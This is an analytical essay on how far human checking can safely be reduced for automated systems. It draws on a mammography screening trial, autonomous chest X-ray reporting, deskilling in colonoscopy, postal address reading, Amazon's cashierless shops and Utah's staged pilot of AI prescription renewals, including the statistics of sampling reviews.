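In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists also used the software as an aid while reading.

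The final results cover 105,934 women. They include interval cancers, which come to light between one screening round and the next and may be cancers that the screening missed. These figures come from Sánchez's review:

| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
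| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial met its goal of showing that interval cancers would not become meaningfully more common. The difference in the table could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

This is strong evidence that a hospital can remove some human checking without missing more cancers, at least for this software in this programme. A 44% cut in readings implies that about 12% of the mammograms had two readers. If the software gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening, as the same version did in Norwegian data, radiologists would have found a cancer in about one in 1,100 low-scoring mammograms and about one in 20 high-scoring ones. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting of this kind may unconsciously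 change how readily radiologists call women back. Any carelessness with the low-scoring mammograms was not enough to cause a clear rise in interval cancers, which is reassuring about the prevalence effect.

Reading with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis. The same uncertainty applies to the higher sensitivity, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success, even one that would never have caused harm.

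The trial also removed the second reader and introduced AI as an aid at the same time, so it cannot show what would happen if a hospital made only one of these changes. The software also changes over time. In the Norwegian data, a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only about 45% of the interval cancers, no more than the old version did. The newer version may be better mainly at recognising the cancers that radiologists find anyway.

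### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram. Oxipit's ChestLink reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. When it classifies an X-ray as having no abnormalities with high confidence, it writes and signs off the report. It escalates all other X-rays to a radiologist.

Hospitals introduce autonomous reporting in three stages. The software first reads old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear. Oxipit's *AI autonomy in medical imaging* reports that this ranges from a few percent to 60%, depending on the hospital. The software then runs alongside the radiologists on live cases, and staff from Oxipit and the hospital investigate any X-ray where the software and the radiologists disagree. It starts reporting by itself only after this second stage. MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest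 X-rays without radiologist involvement* reports that ChestLink spent more than a year in supervised use at several sites and processed over 500,000 X-rays before it received its European certification.

The strength of the evidence from the middle stage depends on whether radiologists can see the software's findings. If the software runs in the background, as in a silent trial, each agreement comes from two separate readings. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* instead describes a stage in which the software drafts reports and staff monitor them. A radiologist who has already seen the word "normal" may be more likely to agree with it, so agreement is weaker evidence. In both arrangements, investigating disagreements will not reveal an abnormality that the software and the radiologist both missed.

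Researchers in Denmark tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients, of which 1,100 were abnormal. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal ones, nearly 27 percentage points more than the radiologists' original reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The gap may overstate how much the radiologists missed, because they can see a minor or long-standing abnormality and leave it out of the report.

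AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reported that ChestLink could have cleared up to 28% of the normal X-rays. That is about 120 of the 1,529 X-rays, or 8% of the total workload. It would also have cleared about ten abnormal ones, or roughly one in 13 of all the X-rays it cleared. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said that his team could not find a single major mistake. The proportion would be lower in a clinic with healthier patients. If 30% of X-rays were abnormal and the software performed equally well, about one in 70 of those it cleared would be abnormal.

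Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, says in *Transforming radiology workflows* that the software did better in Leiden, in the Netherlands, where it could have cleared 15% to 20% of about 20,000 X-rays with 99.9% sensitivity.

Rereading a sample of the X-rays the software has cleared gives limited reassurance when errors are rare. Suppose a hospital lets the software clear 20,000 X-rays a year and has radiologists reread 1,000 of them. If they find no mistakes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 60 missed abnormalities a year. The prevalence effect would also apply to the rereading, so the radiologists might miss some errors in the sample.

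### Whether checkers lose their skill

Bainbridge argued that automation wears away the skills it depends on. If this is right, doctors who work with image-reading software will get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found the first direct evidence of this in medicine. They studied doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

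The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

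The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. They could not rule out an effect of workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, and that doctors may have done worse because they were busier.

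The fall may also have been mostly in less dangerous growths. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers, though cancers were too few for a useful comparison.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

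| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the beginning and the end. The confidence intervals also exclude a fall as large as the Polish one. But the trials measured different outcomes. Sánchez notes that the extra adenomas doctors found with similar software in a randomised trial were mostly small. The Norwegian measure would not show whether doctors had lost the ability to spot growths under 5 millimetres. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian result makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but a smaller loss remains possible.

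In a published exchange about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that some loss of skill may be harmless. Doctors who rely on the software to spot growths might focus more on examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The loss becomes unsafe if they can no longer cope when the software fails or is unavailable. Other correspondents were more worried about trainees, who might learn to look for the software's marks and never learn to search properly.

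The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses, and suggested that psychological nudges or techniques that force users to think might help. It also pointed out that if doctors lose skill, trials may make the software look better than it is, because doctors in the comparison group may be worse than they were before the software existed. With the Polish figures, a system that brought doctors back to 28.4% would appear to add 6 percentage points, although patients would be no better off than at the start.

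Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. A hospital could do both by switching the software off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did. Patients on those days would miss any benefit the software brings. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

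## Mail sorting and cashierless shops

Oxipit's ChestLink signs off X-rays when its confidence is high and leaves the rest to radiologists. The US Postal Service has split address reading between machines and people in a similar way since 1994, long enough to show how the human role can change over several decades. Amazon's cashierless shops also relied on people behind the scenes, but it is much less clear how much of the work they did.

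### Thirty years of reading envelopes

A sorting machine photographs each letter and tries to read the address. If it fails, it sends the image to a remote encoding centre, where an operator keys in the missing information so that the letter can continue. The letter stays at the sorting plant, so an operator in Salt Lake City can deal with mail in Virginia.

This is a form of escalation. The machine has produced no usable answer, so the operator has little to defer to, and automation bias is less of a danger than it is for a radiologist reading a mammogram that software has marked.

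In the late 1990s the Postal Service had 55 of these centres. Its machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed in that decade, and about 99% by 2024, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Since 2014 only the first centre, in Salt Lake City, has remained open. In 2024 it had more than 730 employees and received about 2.3 million images a day. If each employee worked 40 hours a week, each would handle one image every six or seven seconds.

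How much work people must do depends on the share of addresses the machines cannot read, and a small change in the reading rate can multiply that share. If the 2.3 million images were the unread 1%, the machines were processing about 230 million addresses a day. The table shows how many employees that volume would require at other reading rates, if everyone worked at the 2024 pace.

| Reading rate | Images for people per day | Employees needed |
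|---|---|---|
| 50% | 115 million | 36,500 |
| 90% | 23 million | 7,300 |
| 98% | 4.6 million | 1,460 |
| 99% | 2.3 million | 730 |
| 99.5% | 1.15 million | 365 |

The decline was partly due to better software, but people also sent far fewer handwritten letters, so the machines had easier mail to read. Comparing the old and new reading rates therefore overstates how much the software improved.

The Postal Service had expected the work to shrink. WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, reported on the closure of one centre that had opened as a temporary site in 1994. Officials said that all 55 centres were closing, and that the workers losing their jobs did not count as full-time employees because the site was never meant to be permanent. But mail volume is so large that even a 1% failure rate leaves a lot of work, and the Salt Lake City centre stayed open, partly by taking on difficult work from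 the others, such as change-of-address mail.

### Why the Postal Service could reduce the work

An address is unusually easy to verify. The Postal Service has a database of the places it delivers to, so if a machine reads "1147 Elm Street" in a town where Elm Street ends at number 900, software can reject the reading. There is no comparable database for checking whether a child is in danger or whether a shadow on a scan is cancer.

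Feedback is also frequent and easy to collect. The operators' answers provide up to 2.3 million potential training examples a day, whereas Allegheny's call workers did not learn what happened to the families they had screened.

Most mistakes are recoverable too. If a letter reaches the wrong house, the resident can hand it back and the sender loses a few days. There are exceptions, such as a ballot that arrives after the election or a legal notice with a deadline, but a typical error does far less harm than a missed tumour.

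The machine sends operators only the images it cannot read with high confidence. This lets the Postal Service use people only for difficult images, but high-confidence misreadings go unchecked. If a machine reads "1147 Elm Street" as "1141 Elm Street" and both houses exist, the address passes the database check and the image never reaches an operator, so even skilled staff cannot catch the error.

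The 99% reading rate therefore does not mean that the machines read 99% of addresses correctly. A postal service could raise the rate by making the machines accept more doubtful images. For example, with a strict threshold, they might accept 950 of every 1,000 addresses and misread two of those. With a looser one, they might accept 990 and misread 12. Loosening the threshold would then cut the operators' work from 50 images to 10 but increase the number of confident misreadings sixfold.

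To find these errors, someone has to reread a random sample of the addresses that the machines accepted, or trace misdelivered letters back to the machine. Rereading requires stored images. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Access Controls Over Mail Imaging Systems* (2016) found that sorting equipment kept images for 4 seconds to 120 days, depending on the type. Where a machine keeps an image for only a few seconds, the Postal Service would have to choose its sample in advance and save those images elsewhere.

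### The dispute over Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system, launched in 2018, uses cameras and weight sensors to work out what each shopper takes. Shoppers present a means of payment at the entrance and leave without going to a till. Fortune (2024) reported that the receipt came by email or app a few minutes to a few hours later.

A shopping basket is harder to verify than an address. A stock count can show that a yoghurt has gone, but not who took it. Shoppers can check their receipts, but someone who took one yoghurt and was charged for two has more reason to complain than someone who took one and was charged for none. Overcharges would therefore make up a larger share of the errors reported in complaints than of all charging errors.

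In May 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on Just Walk Out as of mid-2022. Their jobs included double-checking some transactions and labelling images and videos to train the model. The system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50, according to a summary of the report in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*.

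The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove Just Walk Out from its US Fresh supermarkets. Many people then took the figures to mean that workers in India had been watching shoppers and adding up their bills.

The 700 reviews per 1,000 sales may have covered fewer than 700 sales, because a large purchase might need several reviews, one for each item the cameras could not identify. If every reviewed sale needed three or four, the reviews would cover only about 200 sales. The figure also does not show whether people completed the reviews before the receipts went out or later, to create training data.

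Amazon objected strongly to the claim that the system relied on human reviewers. Its spokesman Nathan Strauss told Retail Dive that the staff mainly annotated video, though they might also validate "a small minority" of visits where the software was not completely confident. He said the number of human reviews was falling year over year. Amazon executive Jon Jenkins told Axios that "way less than 1,000" people helped to check receipts (*Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out*, 2024).

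Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the fullest reply in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. Kumar said that when the software's confidence fell below a threshold, a person might verify the purchase. Staff also examined some cases close to the threshold and a small sample of videos to measure accuracy, because the system "can't audit itself". He said the vast majority of receipts went out automatically but would not give the percentage.

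Kumar said the figure of 700 reviews sounded high, but he did not know whether it was right. He agreed that Amazon had annotated a "significant portion" of early transactions in its large shops. He said the annotation was for training the algorithms and did not happen while the system was generating receipts.

### What the evidence establishes

The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested, since both describe people labelling footage and validating some purchases. They may also cover different periods. The 700 reviews date from mid-2022, while Amazon was mostly describing its practice in 2024. A system could need a lot of human involvement when it is first used in large supermarkets and much less two years later.

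The reported target is some evidence that Amazon considered the human work excessive, because meeting it would have meant cutting reviews by a factor of 14 to 35. But a company might set such a target to save money on labelling, so the target does not show that most receipts depended on people.

Amazon's denials are also compatible with human involvement. Amazon (2024) said that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", but a person could still watch a recording afterwards and decide what to charge. Kumar's account of low-confidence purchases suggests that this sometimes happened.

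Late receipts are weak evidence for either side. Receipts would be late if purchases were waiting for a reviewer. But Amazon says its older model, which processed a shopper's actions one after another, could also take time to reach a confident answer when, for example, another customer blocked a camera. In 2024 Amazon replaced that model with one that analyses all the sensor data together, which it says is more accurate.

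The withdrawal from Fresh supermarkets does not settle the matter either. Kumar told GeekWire that large shops needed many expensive cameras and sensors, and that people doing a big grocery shop wanted to see their spending as they went. Human reviews may have added to the cost, but neither side has published how much.

### Corrections that train the system

A person who settles a doubtful purchase also produces a label, a record of what the video shows, that Amazon can use to train the software. Kumar described a cycle in which staff labelled many shopping sessions, the team ran its algorithms to find gaps in the data, and staff then labelled more sessions to fill them. If this works, the algorithm needs less human help with each round.

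Amazon has used a similar arrangement in its warehouses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) reported that cameras there monitor workers as they put products on shelves, and that a reviewer elsewhere watches the video when the AI fails. The reviewer's answers help improve Amazon's machine learning tools. A reviewer in Bengaluru called the work "very hectic" and said that he had to be at his screen for at least eight hours and could not risk blinking. A tired reviewer's mistake could harm both the case at hand and the training data.

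Training the software only on labels from purchases it was unsure about would do little to correct the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Kumar's small sample of videos could supply labels for some of those mistakes, if staff pick some of the videos at random.

### Where the product is now

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops. Most were due to close by 1 February, and those in California were to stay open longer, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon's store closures may signal for unattended retail*. Amazon still sells Just Walk Out to other businesses. By May 2026 it counted more than 360 third-party locations in five countries, up from about 140 in April 2024, and was using the system in more than 40 of its own warehouse breakrooms. New installations continue, including one described in VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen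 Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026).

Amazon's cashierless system now handles simpler purchases than it did in supermarkets. Amazon reported 17.7 million shopping sessions and 36.7 million items over a year, or about two items per session. The system uses radio tags for clothing, which is hard to identify by camera because it folds and drapes. A fall in human reviews since 2022 could therefore come from smaller baskets as well as better software, much as the decline of handwriting helped the Postal Service.

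### Telling checking from doing

In the 1990s the Postal Service's machines could read at most half of the addresses, so people did much of the reading. By 2024 the process was largely automatic, and people handled the exceptions. Operators' work may have looked much the same in both periods, so watching them would not show how much the system depended on people.

The number of reviews can be equally unhelpful. Here are two invented shops, in which no sale has more than one review and reviewers are always right:

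| Per 1,000 sales | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 700 | 700 |
| Reviews completed before the receipt | 50 | 700 |
| Receipts corrected before sending | 10 | 400 |

Without reviewers, Shop A would send out 10 more wrong receipts per 1,000 sales, and Shop B 400 more. Reviewers at Shop A are checking a system that mostly works, while those at Shop B are doing a large part of the task themselves.

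A staff of "way less than 1,000" would also be consistent with either review rate. If a review takes two minutes and a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, 17.7 million sessions would require about 230 people at 700 reviews per 1,000 sessions, and about 16 people at 50 per 1,000.

To tell which shop Just Walk Out resembles, an outsider would need to know what share of sales a person reviewed before the receipt went out and how often the review changed the result. Amazon would have to count labelling for training separately and break the figures down by year and type of shop, because a new supermarket and a familiar snack bar may need very different amounts of human help. An outsider would also need the error rate in a random sample of receipts that nobody had reviewed, since Amazon could reduce its human reviews by accepting more doubtful purchases.

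The time reviewers spend on each sale also matters. If a remote reviewer spends 90 seconds on a purchase that a cashier could ring up in 60, the shop has moved the cashier's work elsewhere and made it slower.

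## Utah's staged trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah has been more open than Amazon, which has published little about how much its reviewers do. The state's written agreement on software that renews prescriptions includes a plan for reducing human review. Physicians first check every renewal before it goes out, then every renewal afterwards, and eventually only a sample.

The software belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted the waiver. The office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should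 change. The state and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), she creates an account, verifies her identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't complete these steps, it stops the request and gives her an email address for technical support.

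The software then looks her up in Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions. If her doctor has changed the dose since the label was printed, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah. Otherwise she answers the software's questions about why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms or recent illnesses. The questions also cover allergies, other medicines and any blood tests the drug requires.

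As its final step, Doctronic's AI system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and the list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes controlled substances. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from AI and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. The company charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

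A physician who checks a Doctronic renewal mostly has the same information the software had, the patient's answers and the dispensing record, so much of the check depends on what the patient says. Allegheny's call workers, by contrast, could open a family's records and find a history that the score had missed.

### The three phases

The agreement sets out these phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
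|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the software has made it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews the whole system once a year. A language model checks every conversation for signs of trouble throughout.

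Utah has changed the rule for ending phase one, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, whereas Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

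The list of eligible drugs is divided into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health. If the groups follow those classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, which could make phase one much longer.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, probably confusing it with phase three. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that phase two requires clinician review soon after a prescription is issued, and that random sampling begins in phase three. The contract changes listed in the state's FAQ don't affect this part of the plan. If 1% of renewals were wrong, a review of 1,000 renewals would include about ten errors, while a 10% sample of them would include about one.

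The agreement is vaguer about what counts as success. In phase one, Doctronic must report how many requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical problem, but the agreement sets no pass mark for any of these. The state's FAQ describes a numeric agreement rate as the usual condition for moving to lighter monitoring, but for Doctronic the published condition is a number of prescriptions plus the office's approval. That discretion lets officials hold the software back despite good figures, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell what result would count as a failure.

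### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and considered the other 31% of escalations overcautious. As shares of all requests, this gives:

| Software's decision | Physician's view | Share of all requests |
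|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 8.7% |

Physicians disagreed with the software on about 15% of requests, and in more than half of those cases they thought it had been too careful. When they questioned a renewal, they typically wanted more information, such as a confirmatory lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so in about 2% of all requests the software recommended a renewal that neither physician approved.

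Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If it included 250 recommended renewals, the 91% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 100, the margin would be nearly 6 points.

Before the pilot, Doctronic had cited a much higher figure from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the company's founders helped write the study and urgent care is a different task. Still, agreement on renewals was lower than a regulator might have expected from the earlier figure.

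Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. This is safe only if the software can distinguish those cases from the ones it was right to escalate. If it can't, and the company releases a third of all escalations anyway, that would be 9.3% of requests, and physicians would have wanted to see about two-thirds of them. The state seems aware of the danger, since its data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says the office is in no hurry to reduce it.

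### What the agreement rates leave out

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its software's recommendations. They may have been honest, but they were judging their employer's product. Seeing the software's answer first may also have swayed them, as with the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The reviewers also judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, a reviewer could agree with a dangerous renewal and it would be counted as a success.

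The 97% figure has another problem, because a second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore turn a disagreement into an approval, but not the reverse. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned about nine, and the second upheld about three of those objections. On a favourable reading, the other six objections were needless and the software was wrong at most about three times in 100.

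The published figures can also be read much less favourably. They would be the same if 27 of the 100 renewals were wrong, no physician ever objected without good reason, and each physician independently noticed only a third of the wrong renewals. The first physician would then catch nine, the second would catch three of those nine, and 18 wrong renewals would go through without an objection. Physicians surely do object needlessly sometimes, so 27% is an extreme estimate, but the 97% figure does not rule it out.

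The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That would be impressive if it came from pairs of physicians who had each judged a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. The slides don't give the rates or explain how the state compared them. If the comparison relied on second opinions about disputed cases, it would provide little evidence about the renewals that nobody disputed.

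Agreement between Doctronic and physicians also doesn't measure patients' health. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. These reports are mildly reassuring, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may not know it, and may not connect it with a renewal if she finds out. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office considered unlikely to harm typical users.

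The office also admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that a renewal is more than a routine administrative task, because a physician has to judge whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right and whether new side effects or interactions have appeared. A patient who keeps renewing without this assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

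The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They pointed out that the software asks about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and that patients must still see a physician regularly, in person or by video. They also said they could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, as long as the reviewing physicians are careful. It is a weaker answer to the board's broader objection, because phase one is meant to test whether the state can remove the protection it cited. The American College of Physicians focused its objection on that removal, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

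In response to the dispute, the state set up a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

Responsibility for mistakes is still hard to assign. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but from phase two on, that physician may not have seen it before it reached the pharmacy. The agreement protects the named physician from state licensing action merely for relying on the software, which makes it harder to turn that person into a moral crumple zone. Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and not applying the cap. Michelle Mello, a Stanford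 health policy scholar and member of the state's advisory group, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract was murky about the company's accountability, according to TechTarget.

### The missing health records

Critics also objected that the software renews prescriptions without the patient's full medical record. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded much of this objection. A dispensing record shows which drugs the patient collected, but a medical record may also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, a bad reaction to a drug, or a hospital letter saying that the patient should stop taking the drug.

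The office considered three options. It could forbid renewals unless Doctronic obtained the record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It could require Doctronic to recommend these steps and ask patients who declined for their reasons. Or it could leave things as they were. It chose to require the recommendation, partly because a strict rule would shut out many people without a regular doctor. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah don't have one.

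The office's main defence was that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests after a brief look, telehealth services often lack the patient's earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. Comparing the software with actual practice is fair, but the pharmacist's power is meant for emergencies. The office also acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that records are most useful in managing long-term illness, which is the kind of care Doctronic's patients need.

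The office also argued, less convincingly, that a strict rule would add little safety because physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one. This doesn't justify going without records in phases two and three, and even in phase one, reviewers can't see blood test results that nobody has obtained.

The office also wrote that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it described blood tests as relevant for metformin and statins, which are both on the list. It then proposed that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill.

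The proposed rules for higher-risk drugs would do more for safety than a general recommendation. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any. The patient would also need up-to-date lab results and a visit to a physician at about day 90. The software could never renew a short course of a steroid such as prednisone by itself.

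### What 250 clean cases can prove

If physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors, that limits how high the rate of serious error is likely to be, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

Let *p* be the probability that a renewal contains a serious error, and *n* the number of renewals that physicians check. If errors occur independently and physicians notice all of them, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

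(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation to get their figure of 275 million miles for automated cars.

Physicians do not notice every error, however. If their catch rate is *c*, each renewal reveals a serious error with probability *pc* instead of *p*. The rule then limits *pc* to 3/*n*, so the bound on the error rate itself is

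*p* ≈ 3/(*nc*)

If physicians catch 60% of serious errors, 250 clean cases support only the claim that fewer than 2% of renewals contain one, and if they catch a third, that limit rises to 3.6%. Nobody has published the catch rate of Doctronic's physicians, so a regulator using this formula would first have to measure it, for instance by planting errors.

The catch rate also differs between kinds of error. A physician has a good chance of spotting the danger when reading that a patient takes ibuprofen with a blood thinner, but almost no chance of spotting a new kidney problem that appears only in the patient's hospital records. The bound becomes useless as *c* approaches zero, so for errors like the missed kidney problem, reviewing 25,000 cases instead of 250 makes little difference.

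The state's change from counting patients to counting prescriptions made each case somewhat less informative. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back for second and third prescriptions. If the software has recorded an allergy wrongly, it may repeat the mistake in every renewal for that patient, so 250 prescriptions from 120 people are weaker evidence than 250 prescriptions from 250 people.

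On the other hand, counting each group of medicines separately was a clear improvement. A pooled set of 1,000 error-free renewals might include only 20 for blood thinners. That would be too few to rule out an error rate as high as about 14% for blood thinners, even if the software handled antihistamines well.

### Rare but serious harm

A drug on the list might seriously harm one patient in several thousand when the software renews it wrongly. Suppose such harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 renewals overall. Physicians with perfect judgment would have a 97.5% chance of seeing no case among the 250 patients of phase one, and an 88% chance of seeing none among the 1,250 patients of phases one and two together. If the software later handled 100,000 renewals a year, it would seriously harm about ten people each year.

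The table shows how many clean cases it would take to rule out various rates of serious error with 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out | Physicians catch every error | Physicians catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |

Collecting 50,000 reviews, the largest of these numbers, would take a long time in phase three. If physicians review 10% of renewals, Doctronic would have to process 500,000 of them.

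That sample also wouldn't prevent much harm. If physicians catch 60% of the errors in the renewals they review, checking 10% of renewals finds 6% of all errors, and only after the pharmacy has received the prescription. The sample is also slow to show that the software has got worse. If physicians reviewed 200 of 2,000 renewals a month and the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, they would find about 2.4 errors a month instead of 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

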